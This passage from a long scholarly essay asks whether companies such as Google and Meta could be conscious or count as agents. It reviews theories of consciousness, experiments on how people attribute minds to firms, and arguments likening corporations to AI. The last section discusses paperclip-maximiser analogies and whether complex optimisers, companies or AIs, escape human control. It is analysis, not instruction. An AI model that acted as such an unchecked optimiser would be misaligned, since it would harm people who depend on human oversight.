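Global workspace theory, on which Heylighen modelled conscious reflection, is more favourable to the idea that companies could be conscious. According to a table by the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Tim Bayne, reproduced in Greenberg's *Consciousness*, the theory holds that consciousness depends on "ignition and broadcast". Results from the brain's specialised parts compete for a small shared space, and the winning result sets off a burst of activity that makes it available to the other parts. Someone who consciously sees a dog can therefore name it, avoid it, stroke it or remember it later.

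A company has plenty of specialists, but it also needs a shared space with limited capacity and a way to broadcast what enters it. Company-wide emails reach everyone, but little stops several executives from sending one on the same morning, and many recipients delete them unread. A dashboard shows the latest figures only to people who look at it, so it is not really a broadcast.

Executive meetings are a better candidate. Time is short, teams compete for a place on the agenda, and what the executives decide affects many departments. In 2020, for example, a Facebook team's proposal about reshared posts reached Zuckerberg, and his answer affected what other teams could do. But a department may learn only the decision, not the evidence behind it. The theory requires the content itself to become available, so that each specialist can use it in its own way.

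Most of a company's information stays in one department, but this doesn't count against companies, since most of what a brain processes also stays unconscious. The test is whether the information that gets through is widely usable. Researchers could check this by comparing facts that reached a company's executives with similar facts that didn't, and counting how many departments changed their plans in response to each. An ordinary quarterly target might not pass, but a serious security flaw might if lawyers, engineers and press officers all learned about it and responded in different ways.

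The likeness could turn out to be false, so it is more than a play on words. Someone who accepts the theory and thinks that only the pattern of information matters should take seriously the possibility that a company is briefly conscious during an emergency. List agrees that the theory permits conscious groups in principle, but doubts that it explains experience at all, because it describes how information becomes available for use and only assumes that available information is also felt.

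Researchers sometimes use "consciousness" to mean only its functional part. *Measuring Organizational Consciousness Through E-Mail Based Social Network Analysis* (Gloor and Fronzetti Colladon, 2015) defines organisational consciousness as a shared understanding of a team's situation that lets its members coordinate. The study compared patterns in a company's email with measures of its performance.

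### Tomasik's Acme Corporation

Brian Tomasik, a writer on consciousness and suffering, compared brains to companies in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. Tomasik rewrote passages from a 2011 review by Lawrence Ward, sentence by sentence, as a description of an imaginary company called Acme. Unlike the usual workspace theory, Ward's theory holds that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, computes the contents of experience, and that the thalamus, a structure deep inside the brain, displays and experiences them.

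| In the brain | At Acme |
|---|---|
| Cortex | Junior employees who analyse data |
| Thalamus, with about 50 clusters of neurons | About 50 managers |
| A thin layer of cells that regulates the thalamus | Consultants, human resources and managers' families |
| Neurons firing in synchrony | Meetings and instant messages |
| Sleep | The end of the working day |
| A split brain | Two office buildings that can no longer communicate |

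Tomasik then asks which part of Acme gives rise to its "corporateness". The question is meant to sound silly, because once we know what everyone at Acme does, there is nothing more to find, and "corporate" is just a label for organisations of that kind. Tomasik thinks "conscious" is a label too, and that neuroscientists who search for the place where experience arises are making the same mistake.

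To find out what a person is conscious of, we usually ask them. Tomasik similarly suggests emailing Acme's communications department and counting as conscious whatever its staff know or can look up in internal announcements. That would include a big announcement but not most of an analyst's daily work. By this test, much of the personal data that Facebook's advertising software used in 2022 would have been unconscious, because the company's engineers couldn't say where it was.

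Tomasik says he didn't understand everything in Ward's article, found no single good match for the layer of regulating cells, and understood synchrony least of all. He also notes that a fraudulent company that exists only on paper could send a detailed reply to an email, so a good answer proves little. He adds that a person's neurons probably transmit far more information each second than the person's emails do, which would make a corporate mind much slower and simpler than a human one.

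Rewriting the sentences also makes companies and brains look more alike than they are. Ward's clusters of neurons don't communicate directly with one another, so Acme's managers don't either, but managers in real companies normally do. A larger problem is that the comparison persuades only people who already doubt that experience is anything beyond how a system functions. Whether someone is in pain seems much harder to settle by definition than whether a freelancer counts as a corporation. Readers who accept Tomasik's view will regard companies as conscious to some degree and disagree only about how broadly to apply the word.

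### Companies that represent themselves

A driver on a familiar road may brake at a red light without noticing that she has seen it. According to higher-order theories, her perception becomes conscious only when she also represents herself as having it. To be conscious, a company would therefore need to represent its own beliefs and goals, and records of its sales or users would not be enough.

Companies produce statements about their own beliefs and knowledge. An annual report may include the sentence "we believe that competition will reduce our revenue", which attributes a belief to the company. The document in which Facebook's engineers compared user data to ink in a lake described what the company didn't know. List sees no barrier to organising a group so that it represents its own states.

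These statements are less clearly of the kind that higher-order theories require. An employee's thought about what Meta believes belongs to the employee, unless Meta has adopted it through some procedure and acts on it. Many higher-order theorists also hold that a state is conscious only if the person is aware of it directly, without working it out from evidence. If a friend tells you that you have been acting jealously, you might believe it without the jealousy becoming conscious. The Facebook engineers seem to have learned about their company in much the same way, by studying its systems as an outside auditor might.

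The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, which helps to control attention and also leads people to say that they have an inner awareness. A company's staffing plan plays the first role fairly well, since it shows how many people are working on each project and managers use it to move them. But it doesn't lead the company to report any inner awareness, which is the main thing the theory is meant to explain.

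Demanding versions of higher-order theory, which require a conscious being to think about its own experiences, may also rule out many animals. List cites the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who notes that even chimpanzees may be unable to think this way. If so, the theory might imply that Meta, with a good internal audit department, has a better claim to consciousness than a rabbit. That seems more a reason to doubt the theory than to worry that Meta is conscious. Koch adds clinical evidence that self-monitoring and insight depend on regions at the front of the cortex, while experience depends on regions further back. If Koch is right, a company could become much better at monitoring itself without coming any closer to having experiences.

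### Why biological views exclude companies

The simplest biological view is that consciousness requires a living brain or something similar. Google contains many thousands of living brains, so the view must be that a conscious thing needs a brain of its own. Some versions add that the neurons must fire together in a particular rhythm. List's objection is that such views exclude companies without much explanation of what makes brains special. Another problem is that people lose consciousness during some epileptic seizures, even though their neurons are firing intensely and in synchrony.

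Seth connects experience with how a brain predicts and regulates the state of its body to keep it alive. Fear, for instance, involves the brain perceiving a racing heart and preparing for danger. On this view, intelligence alone gives no reason to expect experience. Kossowska (2026), in *Prof. Anil Seth TED Talk*, reports that Seth argued in a Vancouver talk that conscious AI is very unlikely.

A company also has to keep itself going, so it forecasts revenue, holds cash in reserve and cuts costs when it is in danger of failing. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) describes a view on which an artificial system would have to be a self-maintaining "prediction machine" to be conscious. A company fits that phrase rather well on a loose reading.

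But a company isn't alive in the sense that matters to Seth. It does little to keep its own parts alive, as the comparison with countries showed. Its employees are separate organisms that regulate their own bodies, and they would survive if the company went bankrupt.

This verdict depends on how much weight one gives to being alive. Every uncontroversial case of consciousness is a living animal, which fits Seth's view, but all those animals also have brains that integrate and share information. Nobody can yet tell from these cases which feature is essential.

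### Indicators designed for AI

Since no theory is generally accepted, some researchers combine several. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and others listed 14 indicators, properties that would make an AI system more likely to be conscious. Chandaria and colleagues explain that the indicators came from workspace, higher-order and attention schema theories, among others. Butlin, Long and their colleagues concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one with the indicators. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) describes each indicator as shifting the probability that a system is conscious without settling the matter.

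Suppose someone gives Google a one in a thousand chance of being conscious, then finds three indicators in it, each three times as likely in a conscious system as in an unconscious one. If the indicators are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the probability becomes about 2.6%. The probability would rise less if all three indicators reflected a single fact, such as that Google has managers who read reports. The threefold ratio is also a guess, since nobody has a group of companies known to be conscious to check it against.

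Companies raise another problem that AI systems mostly don't, because every employee already has the indicators. A careless assessor could therefore find them all in any company, or in any other group of people. A fair assessment would count only what the organisation does and ignore whatever happens entirely inside one person's head. For example, integration belongs to the company if reports fit together only because of how several departments and programs pass them on, but not if one executive reads every report and sees how they fit together.

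The list also assumes there is one system to assess. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* treats whether there is one as a separate question that indicators can't answer, so an assessor would first have to settle what "Google" refers to. The original list assumed that the right computations are enough for consciousness, so it can't persuade anyone who thinks consciousness depends on biology. Chandaria and colleagues extend the method to cover biological theories and integrated information theory, which is fairer but makes it harder for a company to do well overall.

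With these changes, the indicators would be useful for comparing how companies are organised, but they would be a poor way to estimate the probability that any company feels something.

| Theory | Condition for consciousness | Closest feature of a platform company | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information, with exclusion | Higher phi than any overlapping system | Links between staff and software | No, while its staff are conscious |
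| Integrated information, without exclusion | Phi above zero, with more phi generally meaning more experience | The same links | Probably very little; nobody can measure it |
| Global workspace | Broadcast of selected information to specialised parts | Executive meetings and emergency alerts | Possible for short periods, if the theory explains experience |
| Higher-order | Suitable representation of one's own mental states | Reports on what the company believes or doesn't know | Doubtful, because the company learns about itself as an outsider would |
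| Attention schema | A simplified model of one's own attention | Staffing plans | Partial match, without any claim to inner awareness |
| Biological | A living body or brain of its own | Financial self-preservation | No |

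## Experiments on the minds people attribute to companies

Many people talk about what Google wants or what Facebook is afraid of. Philosophers and psychologists call this mind attribution, and they have run experiments to find out which mental states people are willing to attribute to companies. The results show only what the participants think, so even if everyone in a survey said that Google feels pain, that wouldn't be evidence that it does. But jurors, customers and voters make such judgements too, which affects whom they blame and whom they feel sorry for.

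### What people say about Acme

In 2008, the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz gave people ten sentences about an imaginary company called Acme and asked how natural each one sounded, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). The five sentences about beliefs, intentions and similar states received average ratings from 5.2 to 6.6, while the five about feelings and other experiences received averages from 2.1 to 4.7. Sytsma and Machery repeated the test with 51 students at the University of Pittsburgh and found a similar gap, which they reported in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*.

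| What the sentence said about Acme | Average rating in the repeat |
|---|---|
| Intends to release a new product in January | 6.5 |
| Has just decided on a new marketing plan | 6.2 |
| Wants to change its image | 6.1 |
| Believes its profit margin will soon increase | 5.8 |
| Knows it can never compete with a rival in pharmaceuticals | 5.6 |
| Is experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising | 4.0 |
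| Is experiencing great joy | 2.9 |
| Is getting depressed | 1.9 |
| Is feeling excruciating pain | 1.6 |
| Is vividly imagining a purple square | 1.6 |

Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness and don't apply it to companies. They compared sentences with and without the word "feeling". People found it fairly natural to say that a company, Acme, "is upset about the court's recent ruling", but not that Acme "is feeling upset".

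Only the first of these sentences explains what Acme is upset about. Sytsma and Machery therefore moved the explanation to the sentence with "feeling", and did the same with a pair about regret.

| Which version included the explanation | Upset | Feeling upset | Regrets | Feeling regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one without "feeling" (Knobe and Prinz) | 5.3 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| The one with "feeling" (Sytsma and Machery) | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

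The gap reversed, although neither reversal was quite statistically significant. Part of the original gap must have come from the missing explanation. But the word "feeling" may also have mattered, because "upset" scored higher than "feeling upset" both with an explanation (5.3 against 3.9) and without one (3.0 against 1.9). This comparison is rough because it combines two groups of people, and the Pittsburgh group rated the experience sentences in the first table lower on average than Knobe and Prinz's participants had.

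In *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, Arico (2010) tested sentences about individuals and about organisations such as McDonald's on about 60 people, with and without context and with and without mention of feeling. Adding context made the sentences about organisations sound more natural, whether or not they mentioned feeling, but made no difference to the sentences about individuals. For example, "Cisco Systems is feeling exhausted" is puzzling by itself but makes more sense with "after a rough day on the Stock Exchange" added. When context was balanced, feeling words had no detectable effect. Arico acknowledges that people may use "feeling" more loosely in some contexts, so someone who accepts the sentence about Cisco need not think that Cisco feels anything.

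Sytsma and Machery also suspected that people were thinking about behaviour that goes with feelings, such as smiling when joyful or lying awake when depressed, which companies don't do. Another 22 people rated sentences about what Acme does. They found it natural to say that Acme was building a factory (6.7), but not that it had insomnia (2.0) or was eating a burrito (1.2). People might therefore reject "Acme is getting depressed" without having any view about Acme's inner life.

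Knobe and Prinz had tried to answer this objection with an example about Microsoft. In it, one department warns the others when cash runs low, and they stop their projects and reflect on their mistakes, much as a depressed person might. Sytsma and Machery gave the same story to 48 people, with Acme in place of Microsoft, and ended it with either "Acme Corporation is depressed" or "Acme Corporation is feeling depressed". The average ratings were 4.1 and 4.0. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference, but Knobe and Prinz's theory predicts a large one.

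The sentences researchers write can also influence the results. In 2012, Brent Strickland and Aysu Suben randomly gave student experimenters one of two opposite hypotheses about group minds and asked them to write sentences to test it. When people online rated the sentences, the experimenters tended to get the result they expected. This can happen without dishonesty. Someone who expects group feelings to sound odd might think of a company imagining a purple square, while someone who expects them to sound natural might think of a team feeling proud.

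Wyrwa (2022, *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*) concludes that Knobe and Prinz's contrast disappeared in better-balanced studies. Wyrwa also doubts that such studies can show whether ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness, because they usually cover only one or two mental states. In an experiment by Sytsma and Machery, people without philosophical training said that a simple robot saw red but did not feel pain, although philosophers count both as experiences. So people who deny that Google feels pain may still think it has other experiences.

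### Groups, members and brain scans

When people say that a company believes something, they might just mean that its staff believe it. In *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions to Group Agents*, Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014) tested this by giving stories about groups to 116 students and faculty members at Yale. In one, some members of a community association want punk music at an event and hate classical, while others feel the opposite, so the association settles on classic rock. In another, an organisation builds a space shuttle, but nobody in it works on every part.

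Participants tended to agree that the association preferred classic rock and that the organisation knew how to build a shuttle, but to deny that any individual member had that preference or knowledge. Conversely, when opponents of the death penalty started a history society with exactly the same members, participants said that all the members wanted to fight the death penalty but that the society did not.

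These answers suggest that talk about a group isn't always shorthand for talk about its members. But each participant answered only one kind of question, about the group or about its members, so nobody had to say that a group had a preference that none of its members shared. "The association prefers classic rock" may also just mean that the association chose it. The shuttle case is closer to List and Pettit's idea of a group belief, but it shows only that people find it natural to say that the organisation "knows" something, as they also say of a library.

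Jenkins and colleagues then scanned the brains of 19 other people while they read about individuals and companies. In one version of a sentence, a man named George Hailwood was sure that rutabaga production was going down. In another, United Food Corp. was sure of this, and a third mentioned only the statistics. Participants also predicted what Hailwood or the company would do in situations such as finding contaminated asparagus, which they could recall or cover up.

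Three brain regions that people use to think about other people's minds were more active for sentences about individuals and companies than for sentences about statistics. The researchers found no significant difference between individuals and companies. They also found none in the prediction task, which used no words like "thinks" or "wants". A study of 19 people would miss a moderate difference about half the time, so this is weak evidence that the brain treats the two in exactly the same way. Jenkins and colleagues also couldn't completely rule out that participants were picturing the companies' employees.

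Even if reading about companies and reading about people produced identical brain activity, this would only show how the readers' brains respond. Jenkins and colleagues cite other studies that found activity in these regions when people thought about nonhuman things with humanlike properties. People probably also use the same regions to follow the plans of a character in a novel, who has no mind.

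### Thinking without feeling

Psychologists now usually divide mind attribution into two dimensions. Perceived agency is the extent to which people think something can plan, intend and act. Perceived experience is the extent to which they think it can have feelings such as pain, joy and fear. People tend to think that robots have agency but little experience, and that the reverse is true of fetuses.

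People usually see companies as closer to robots. In Scientific American, Knobe describes a comparison of God with Google in which both produced the same pattern of responses, and people seem to think that both have many mental states but can't truly feel. In one of Knobe and Prinz's experiments, people were much more willing to say that a chair enchanted by a sorceress could feel happy or sad (5.6 out of 7) than that Acme could (1.8). The chair has a body, and *The paradox of group mind* lists the lack of one as a possible reason why people attribute so little experience to groups.

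In *Corporations are Cyborgs* (2014), Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier reported four experiments on the moral effects of this pattern. People were angry at companies that did wrong but had little sympathy for companies that were victims. How much people thought a victim could feel helped to explain how much sympathy they had for it. People saw a sports team as higher in experience and lower in agency than companies, and they felt more sympathy and less anger toward it.

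The sympathy gap disappeared when the participants were senior executives, who may know more about what companies are like or may just identify with them. It also disappeared when the researchers described Google in humanlike terms, which made people think Google was more capable of feeling. The second result is probably the clearest sign in these studies that the feelings people attribute to a company depend on how someone describes it.

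People may sympathise less with companies partly for reasons unrelated to whether they think companies can feel. *Feeling empathy for organizations* points out that people generally feel less concern for a group than for one individual, and that earlier research often compared organisations with a single person or a small group. Someone might therefore feel less sorry for a bankrupt company than for its bankrupt owner even if they thought both could suffer.

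### What makes a company seem to have a mind

How unified a company seems influences the mind people attribute to it. In *Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions* (2019), Tanibe, Hashimoto and colleagues gave 117 students in the Tokyo area descriptions of a food company and a university club. Some students read that the company's departments cooperated and knew about each other's work, while others read that the departments worked independently. The students then rated the mental capacities of the company and of its employees from 1 to 5.

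| What the students rated | Unified company | Loosely organised company |
|---|---|---|
| The company's agency | 3.85 | 2.62 |
| The company's experience | 3.18 | 2.65 |
| The employees' agency | 3.43 | 3.64 |
| The employees' experience | 3.59 | 3.58 |

Participants attributed much more agency and somewhat more experience to the unified company than to the loose one. They attributed slightly less agency to its employees than to the loose company's, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. The drop was larger and clearer for club members, from 3.88 to 3.36. Adam Waytz and Liane Young had already found in *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off* that people who attributed more mind to a group attributed less to its members. Tanibe and colleagues think this happens with agency because one agent is enough to explain an action. Many people can suffer from the same event, so participants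 can attribute feelings to the company without attributing fewer to its staff.

A company's purpose and members also affect how much feeling people attribute to it. Tang and Gray, in *Do Companies Think and Feel?* (2023), argue that companies seem unfeeling partly because researchers have often asked about profit-seeking firms staffed by corporate professionals. In their four studies, people attributed as much capacity to feel to an organisation whose members and goals were rich in feeling as they did to a person. This effect occurred with anger as well as warmer feelings.

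Quintelier (2022), in *Stakeholder-Oriented Firms Have Feelings and Moral Standing Too*, found something similar in five experiments. In the first, 82 people read about a grocery chain that put either profit or the welfare of its customers, suppliers and staff first. On a seven-point scale, they rated the caring chain 4.94 for experience and the profit-seeking one 3.05, but gave the two almost the same rating for agency (4.80 and 4.61). In the last experiment, which used a mock website, 185 people again rated the caring firm higher for experience (5.08 against 3.62). They also thought it was more wrong to harm or steal from that firm, and more important to protect it.

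People may also confuse having a mind with being good. According to Ethical Systems' *Corporations Are More Insect than Person*, the psychologist Nina Strohminger found that people see corporations they consider morally better as more like persons. If so, a high rating for "feelings" may partly reflect moral approval.

### Digital firms

Customers of a platform company rarely deal with a person, which may make the company seem more like a machine. In *Digital Is Different* (2023), van Houwelingen and Stoelhorst report four experiments on this with a total of 819 people. In the first, 124 students read about a clothing retailer that sold either mainly through shops or only online. The online version got an average experience score of 31 and the version with shops got 49, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The agency scores were nearly the same, at 60 and 59.

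The second experiment, with 242 students, also measured how people would treat the firm, an online retailer. The students trusted it less and were less willing to buy from it. They were also somewhat less willing to return clothes it had sent them by mistake.

The results for an insurance broker were weaker. Among 206 students, those who read about the highly digital broker expected fewer chances to be warm and helpful there, but they were no less willing overall to apply for a job. In the last experiment, 247 adults saw the digital broker as much less able to feel and trusted it somewhat less, but were about as willing to buy from it as from a less digital one. So there is good evidence that people see digital firms as less able to feel, and some evidence that people trust them less, but it's much less clear that these firms lose business as a result.

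None of these experiments used a search engine or a social network. People already have opinions about Google and Facebook, and a short description may not change them much. If the pattern extends to platforms, people will tend to see them as fully capable of planning harm but hardly capable of suffering it.

### Who gets the anger and the sympathy

Suppose a newspaper runs the headline "Facebook knew its app kept teenagers awake and chose growth". This wording treats the company as a single agent with knowledge and a goal. Going by Rai and Diermeier's results, readers will probably be angry with the company and have little sympathy if a court fines it. If the trade-off between groups and members applies, they will also hold Facebook's managers slightly less responsible than if the headline had begun "Facebook managers knew". Tanibe and colleagues didn't measure blame, and their participants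 rated the unified company's employees only 0.2 points lower in agency, so a single headline probably wouldn't reduce the managers' blame much.

Describing the company as something that feels has different effects. In Tang and Gray's last study, people thought that organisations that seemed more capable of feeling apologised more sincerely after wrongdoing, and they forgave them more. The same researchers had found in *CEOs imbue organizations with feelings increasing punishment satisfaction and apology effectiveness* that a chief executive can make a company seem to have feelings. People then found it more satisfying to punish the company, presumably because they thought it could suffer, but they were also more willing to accept its apology. The public might therefore be more forgiving of a platform with a famous founder when the founder apologises, and its critics might find a large fine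 more satisfying.

Companies can use these effects deliberately. A firm that wants sympathy can give its website a warm tone and talk about how much it cares. This is easy to do and is not evidence that the firm feels anything. Critics who call a platform a cold, calculating intelligence reduce sympathy for it but not blame, since the digital retailer seemed just as capable of forming intentions as the one with shops.

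Courts have also heard arguments about whether companies have feelings. Quintelier recounts that AT&T claimed privacy rights on the grounds that a company can be embarrassed, while a court in the Philippines refused to award companies moral damages because they have "no feelings, no emotions and no sense". The US Supreme Court rejected AT&T's claim in 2011 without deciding whether AT&T could feel embarrassed. The law protected "personal privacy", and the court relied largely on the fact that people don't ordinarily use "personal" to describe companies.

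## Does the description explain more than its rivals?

People in the experiments mostly saw companies as able to plan but barely able to feel. Several computer scientists and science fiction writers hold a similar view for different reasons, arguing that companies are a kind of artificial intelligence that people have lived with for centuries. Calling a platform company an artificial intelligence is useful only if it explains or predicts something that plainer descriptions miss.

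### Companies as artificial intelligences

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) uses the definition of an agent from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. An agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, as a robot does with cameras and motors. A platform company's logs of what users do could count as sensors, and its ranking system as an actuator. Kuipers adds that an intelligent agent must store knowledge and reason with it. A company keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos, but most is in the heads of its staff. It reasons through business processes, such as when managers check a colleague's proposal against the company's priorities before anyone acts on it.

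Kuipers argues that a large company is a different agent from its leader, and gives the example of Apple getting rid of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. The example shows that Apple was distinct from Jobs, but it doesn't show that Apple was anything more than the people who opposed him. Kuipers accepts that the event can be described as a political struggle among managers. He thinks the struggle was also how Apple made its decision, much as competing signals between neurons determine what a brain does.

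Even a thermostat meets the textbook definition, because it senses the temperature and switches on the heating. *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) separates three levels of intelligence. The lowest, choosing good actions here and now, roughly matches the textbook definition. The middle level adds learning over a lifetime, and the highest adds a long list of human abilities, including self-awareness, language and feelings. A platform company that learns from thousands of tests a year arguably reaches the middle level. Kuipers doesn't claim that companies reach the highest, because he thinks they are probably not conscious and can't feel shame or guilt.

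In *Emergences*, the inventor Danny Hillis (2019) makes the stronger claim that companies, though people create them to serve people, develop goals of their own, which don't quite match those of their founders, shareholders, staff or customers. He thinks information technology has made this more likely, because it allows much larger companies to hold together and enforces rules that an employee might once have ignored out of kindness or common sense. One of his examples is Facebook, which made it easier for conspiracy theorists to form groups. Nobody at Facebook decided that it should, and Hillis says the effect emerged from the business model.

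But an effect that nobody chose isn't necessarily a goal. A company with a goal should change what it does when something gets in the way of that goal. If the conspiracy groups had started to shrink, Facebook probably wouldn't have tried to revive them unless people were also spending less time on the site. Engagement, which managers did choose, is therefore a better candidate for Facebook's goal.

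Charles Stross, a science fiction writer, called companies "very old, very slow" AIs in a talk in Leipzig in December 2017. He compared them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would turn everything it could reach into them. He said that Tesla maximises batteries and SpaceX maximises cargo in orbit, but that all companies share an unstated goal of generating revenue, because those that don't will go bust or be bought. He also said revenue is as vital to companies as breathing is to mammals. This comparison weakens his case, because mammals need to breathe but don't try to breathe as much as possible. A company may likewise need revenue to survive without trying to maximise it.

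Chiang, who thinks companies lack insight, made a similar comparison the same month. He began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought technologists found this plausible because they already knew organisations that pursued growth in the same way. His example was Uber, which tried to get more drivers with new cars by persuading people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducting the payments from their earnings. Boing Boing (2017) reported that Stross, too, thought technology billionaires were projecting their fears about their own businesses onto computers.

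A technology firm differs from the strawberry picker in two important ways. The firm can change its goal, whereas the AI in the story can't. Kuipers notes that American law lets a board consider employees, customers and the environment if it can justify this by the shareholders' long-term interests. The AI also has nobody to stop it. Chiang saw a parallel because governments hardly regulated the internet in 2017, but courts have since ordered Meta to change some of its products.

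### Does complexity put a company beyond control?

Hillis argues that no individual can control a large company. The argument relies on the law of requisite variety, a principle from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. In Hillis's wording, a controller must have as many states as the thing it controls, and a large company has far more possible states than any one person can keep track of.

In this form the law is too strong, because it would rule out a kettle's switch. The water has vastly more possible states than the switch, yet the switch reliably turns the kettle off when the water boils. It only has to control whether the water goes on heating, not the state of each molecule.

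Cyberneticists usually apply the law to problems and responses. Suppose 1,000 different problems can hit a company, and the same response to any two of them leads to different results. A chief executive who has only 10 possible responses can't reduce the number of different results below 1,000 / 10 = 100. Ten responses are enough if all 100 results are acceptable, but not if the executive wants one exact result every time. So what a person can control depends on how precise the control has to be.

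Google's chief executive can't choose the results of billions of searches, but can close a product. Zuckerberg changed the purpose of Facebook's main page in 2018, and Musk reversed Twitter's ban on Trump after buying the company. People can also give themselves more ways to respond by hiring auditors, writing software or passing laws. Hillis's argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that leaders of large companies will often fail to prevent side effects that nobody is measuring, such as the anger that Facebook's 2018 change encouraged.

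Hillis concedes that people have some power over companies and calls the issue a question of the balance of power. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who was present, objected that people became healthier and safer as large companies and states developed. She saw no principle that would make the goals of companies conflict with those of people. So someone who thinks Facebook's goals are harmful needs evidence about Facebook itself, although her point doesn't show that any particular company is harmless.

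### What the analogy can prove

In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a reply to Chiang on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander agreed that companies and future AIs are alike in some ways, because both are "non-human optimizers" that pursue a goal without taking into account everything people value. Facebook "knows" that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, since it consists of people who know it, but it has no incentive to act on this.

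Alexander objected to using the likeness as evidence that fears about AI are absurd. Stars resemble fusion power plants, but nobody would conclude that fusion power plants are impossible. He also thought it too easy to accuse people of projection. By the same method, one could argue that physicists believe in black holes because they are projecting their experience of famous physicists absorbing all the research money.

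Some of Alexander's readers thought he had misread Chiang, who they said was warning about capitalism and using AI only as an illustration. Capitalism does seem to be Chiang's main concern, but he also wrote that fears about AI, though genuine, don't reflect a real threat, so Alexander was answering something Chiang had said.

The reply's list of other optimisers is more useful for understanding platform companies. It includes evolution, which has no beliefs or plans but still produces animals that are good at reproducing. A company could therefore become very good at holding people's attention without being an agent, just by keeping whatever worked and dropping whatever didn't. Companies do roughly this when they test thousands of changes on their users.

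People also draw opposite conclusions from the analogy between companies and AI. According to *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, Katja Grace treats the track record of companies as a reason to doubt the basic argument that AI is dangerous. If both companies and AIs are powerful optimisers with the wrong goals, and companies haven't destroyed humanity, perhaps AIs won't either. The comparison can't support both Stross's conclusion and Grace's unless they say which features of companies matter and why an AI would share them.

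### Human speed and human conversation

In another reply, Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* accepts that companies are intelligent agents but argues that they can't be much cleverer than people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because many people can work on separate parts. But a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010 could have done little better than choose its best player. According to the article, business strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee.

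Robert Miles's video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* explains part of the reason with a simple model. Suppose the quality of people's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20. The best of 100 independent ideas will then average about 150, and the best of 1,000 only about 165. (Miles gives lower figures, about 125 and 135, which would require a standard deviation of roughly 10.) The gains shrink quickly and depend on managers recognising the best idea. Miles mentions a move that experts at first took for a mistake, but that helped the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A committee of Go players would probably have rejected it.

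This last limit applies less to platform companies, because they can identify some good ideas by testing them on users, without anyone having to recognise them first. But a two-week test can't evaluate a plan for the next ten years, so managers still need to recognise a good one.

Miles also distinguishes how much work a system finishes from how quickly it reacts. Posting someone a hard disk can move more data per day than a slow internet connection, although no data arrives until the disk does. Companies can likewise do an enormous amount of work but take a long time to respond to anything. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of what makes them controllable, because governments are sometimes fast enough to deal with them. But governments can also be too slow. Meta's staff called some of its features "addictive-like" in 2018, and a court in New Mexico didn't order changes until 2026.

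Companies use AI, though Miles assumed for simplicity that they don't. Ranking systems choose posts in a fraction of a second, and AI now writes most of Google's new code. The limits of human speed and conversation therefore apply mainly to decisions that people still make together, such as whether to act on a warning. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* describes companies as close to collective superintelligence, one of three kinds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes, but not to the kinds that depend on speed or on better thinking. One reader replied that clever enough organisation might let many ordinary minds imitate a greater one. If so, the answer for a particular firm depends on how well it organises its people, which even a large firm may not do well.

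### List's more careful parallel

List also compares companies with AI, and argues that agency doesn't depend on what a system is made of. An animal's agency has biological hardware, a robot's has electronic hardware, and a company's has social hardware, meaning people who follow procedures. He therefore suggests that group agents are a special case of AI, but he doesn't claim that companies are superintelligent, out of control or hostile. He expects the boundaries between the three kinds of agent to blur as organisations use more technology. A platform company, whose procedures are partly software, already combines social and electronic hardware.

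List also points out that a company can't act unless some of its members do, whereas an AI system's designers only influence it from outside, as parents influence a child. For example, a board can't turn down a merger unless some people vote, but a driverless car can turn left without anyone doing anything at that moment.

This version avoids most of the objections to Stross and Hillis, but it still relies on List's claim that social science needs to treat some organisations as agents. So it matters whether other descriptions explain the same behaviour equally well.

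### Three rival descriptions

The simplest alternative is that a company is a set of people who respond to incentives. They do what brings them pay, promotion and safety from prosecution, and the company's behavior is the result. Arbital gives the example of an executive who passes up company profit for fear of personal legal liability. This would baffle someone who viewed the company only as a profit-seeker.

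A company could also be described as a social technology, a way of processing information that isn't itself an agent. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes markets and bureaucracies this way. Both compress a complicated world into simple summaries. A buyer can tell from the price how scarce copper is without knowing what happened at the mine. Such summaries are useful but leave things out, sometimes with terrible results. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks reduced the economy to a few variables and paid little attention to housing, where instability was building.

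Farrell and colleagues suggest that we see such systems as agents because stories about characters are easier to think about than large-scale arrangements. They mainly discuss AI models and mention companies only in passing, so applying the idea to Meta goes further than they do. In their account, people and animals can revise their picture of a changing world and come up with new goals, while social technologies can't do either without the people who use them. A platform company can do both, but a defender of their account would say that its staff do the revising and use the company's forms and figures only to share the results.

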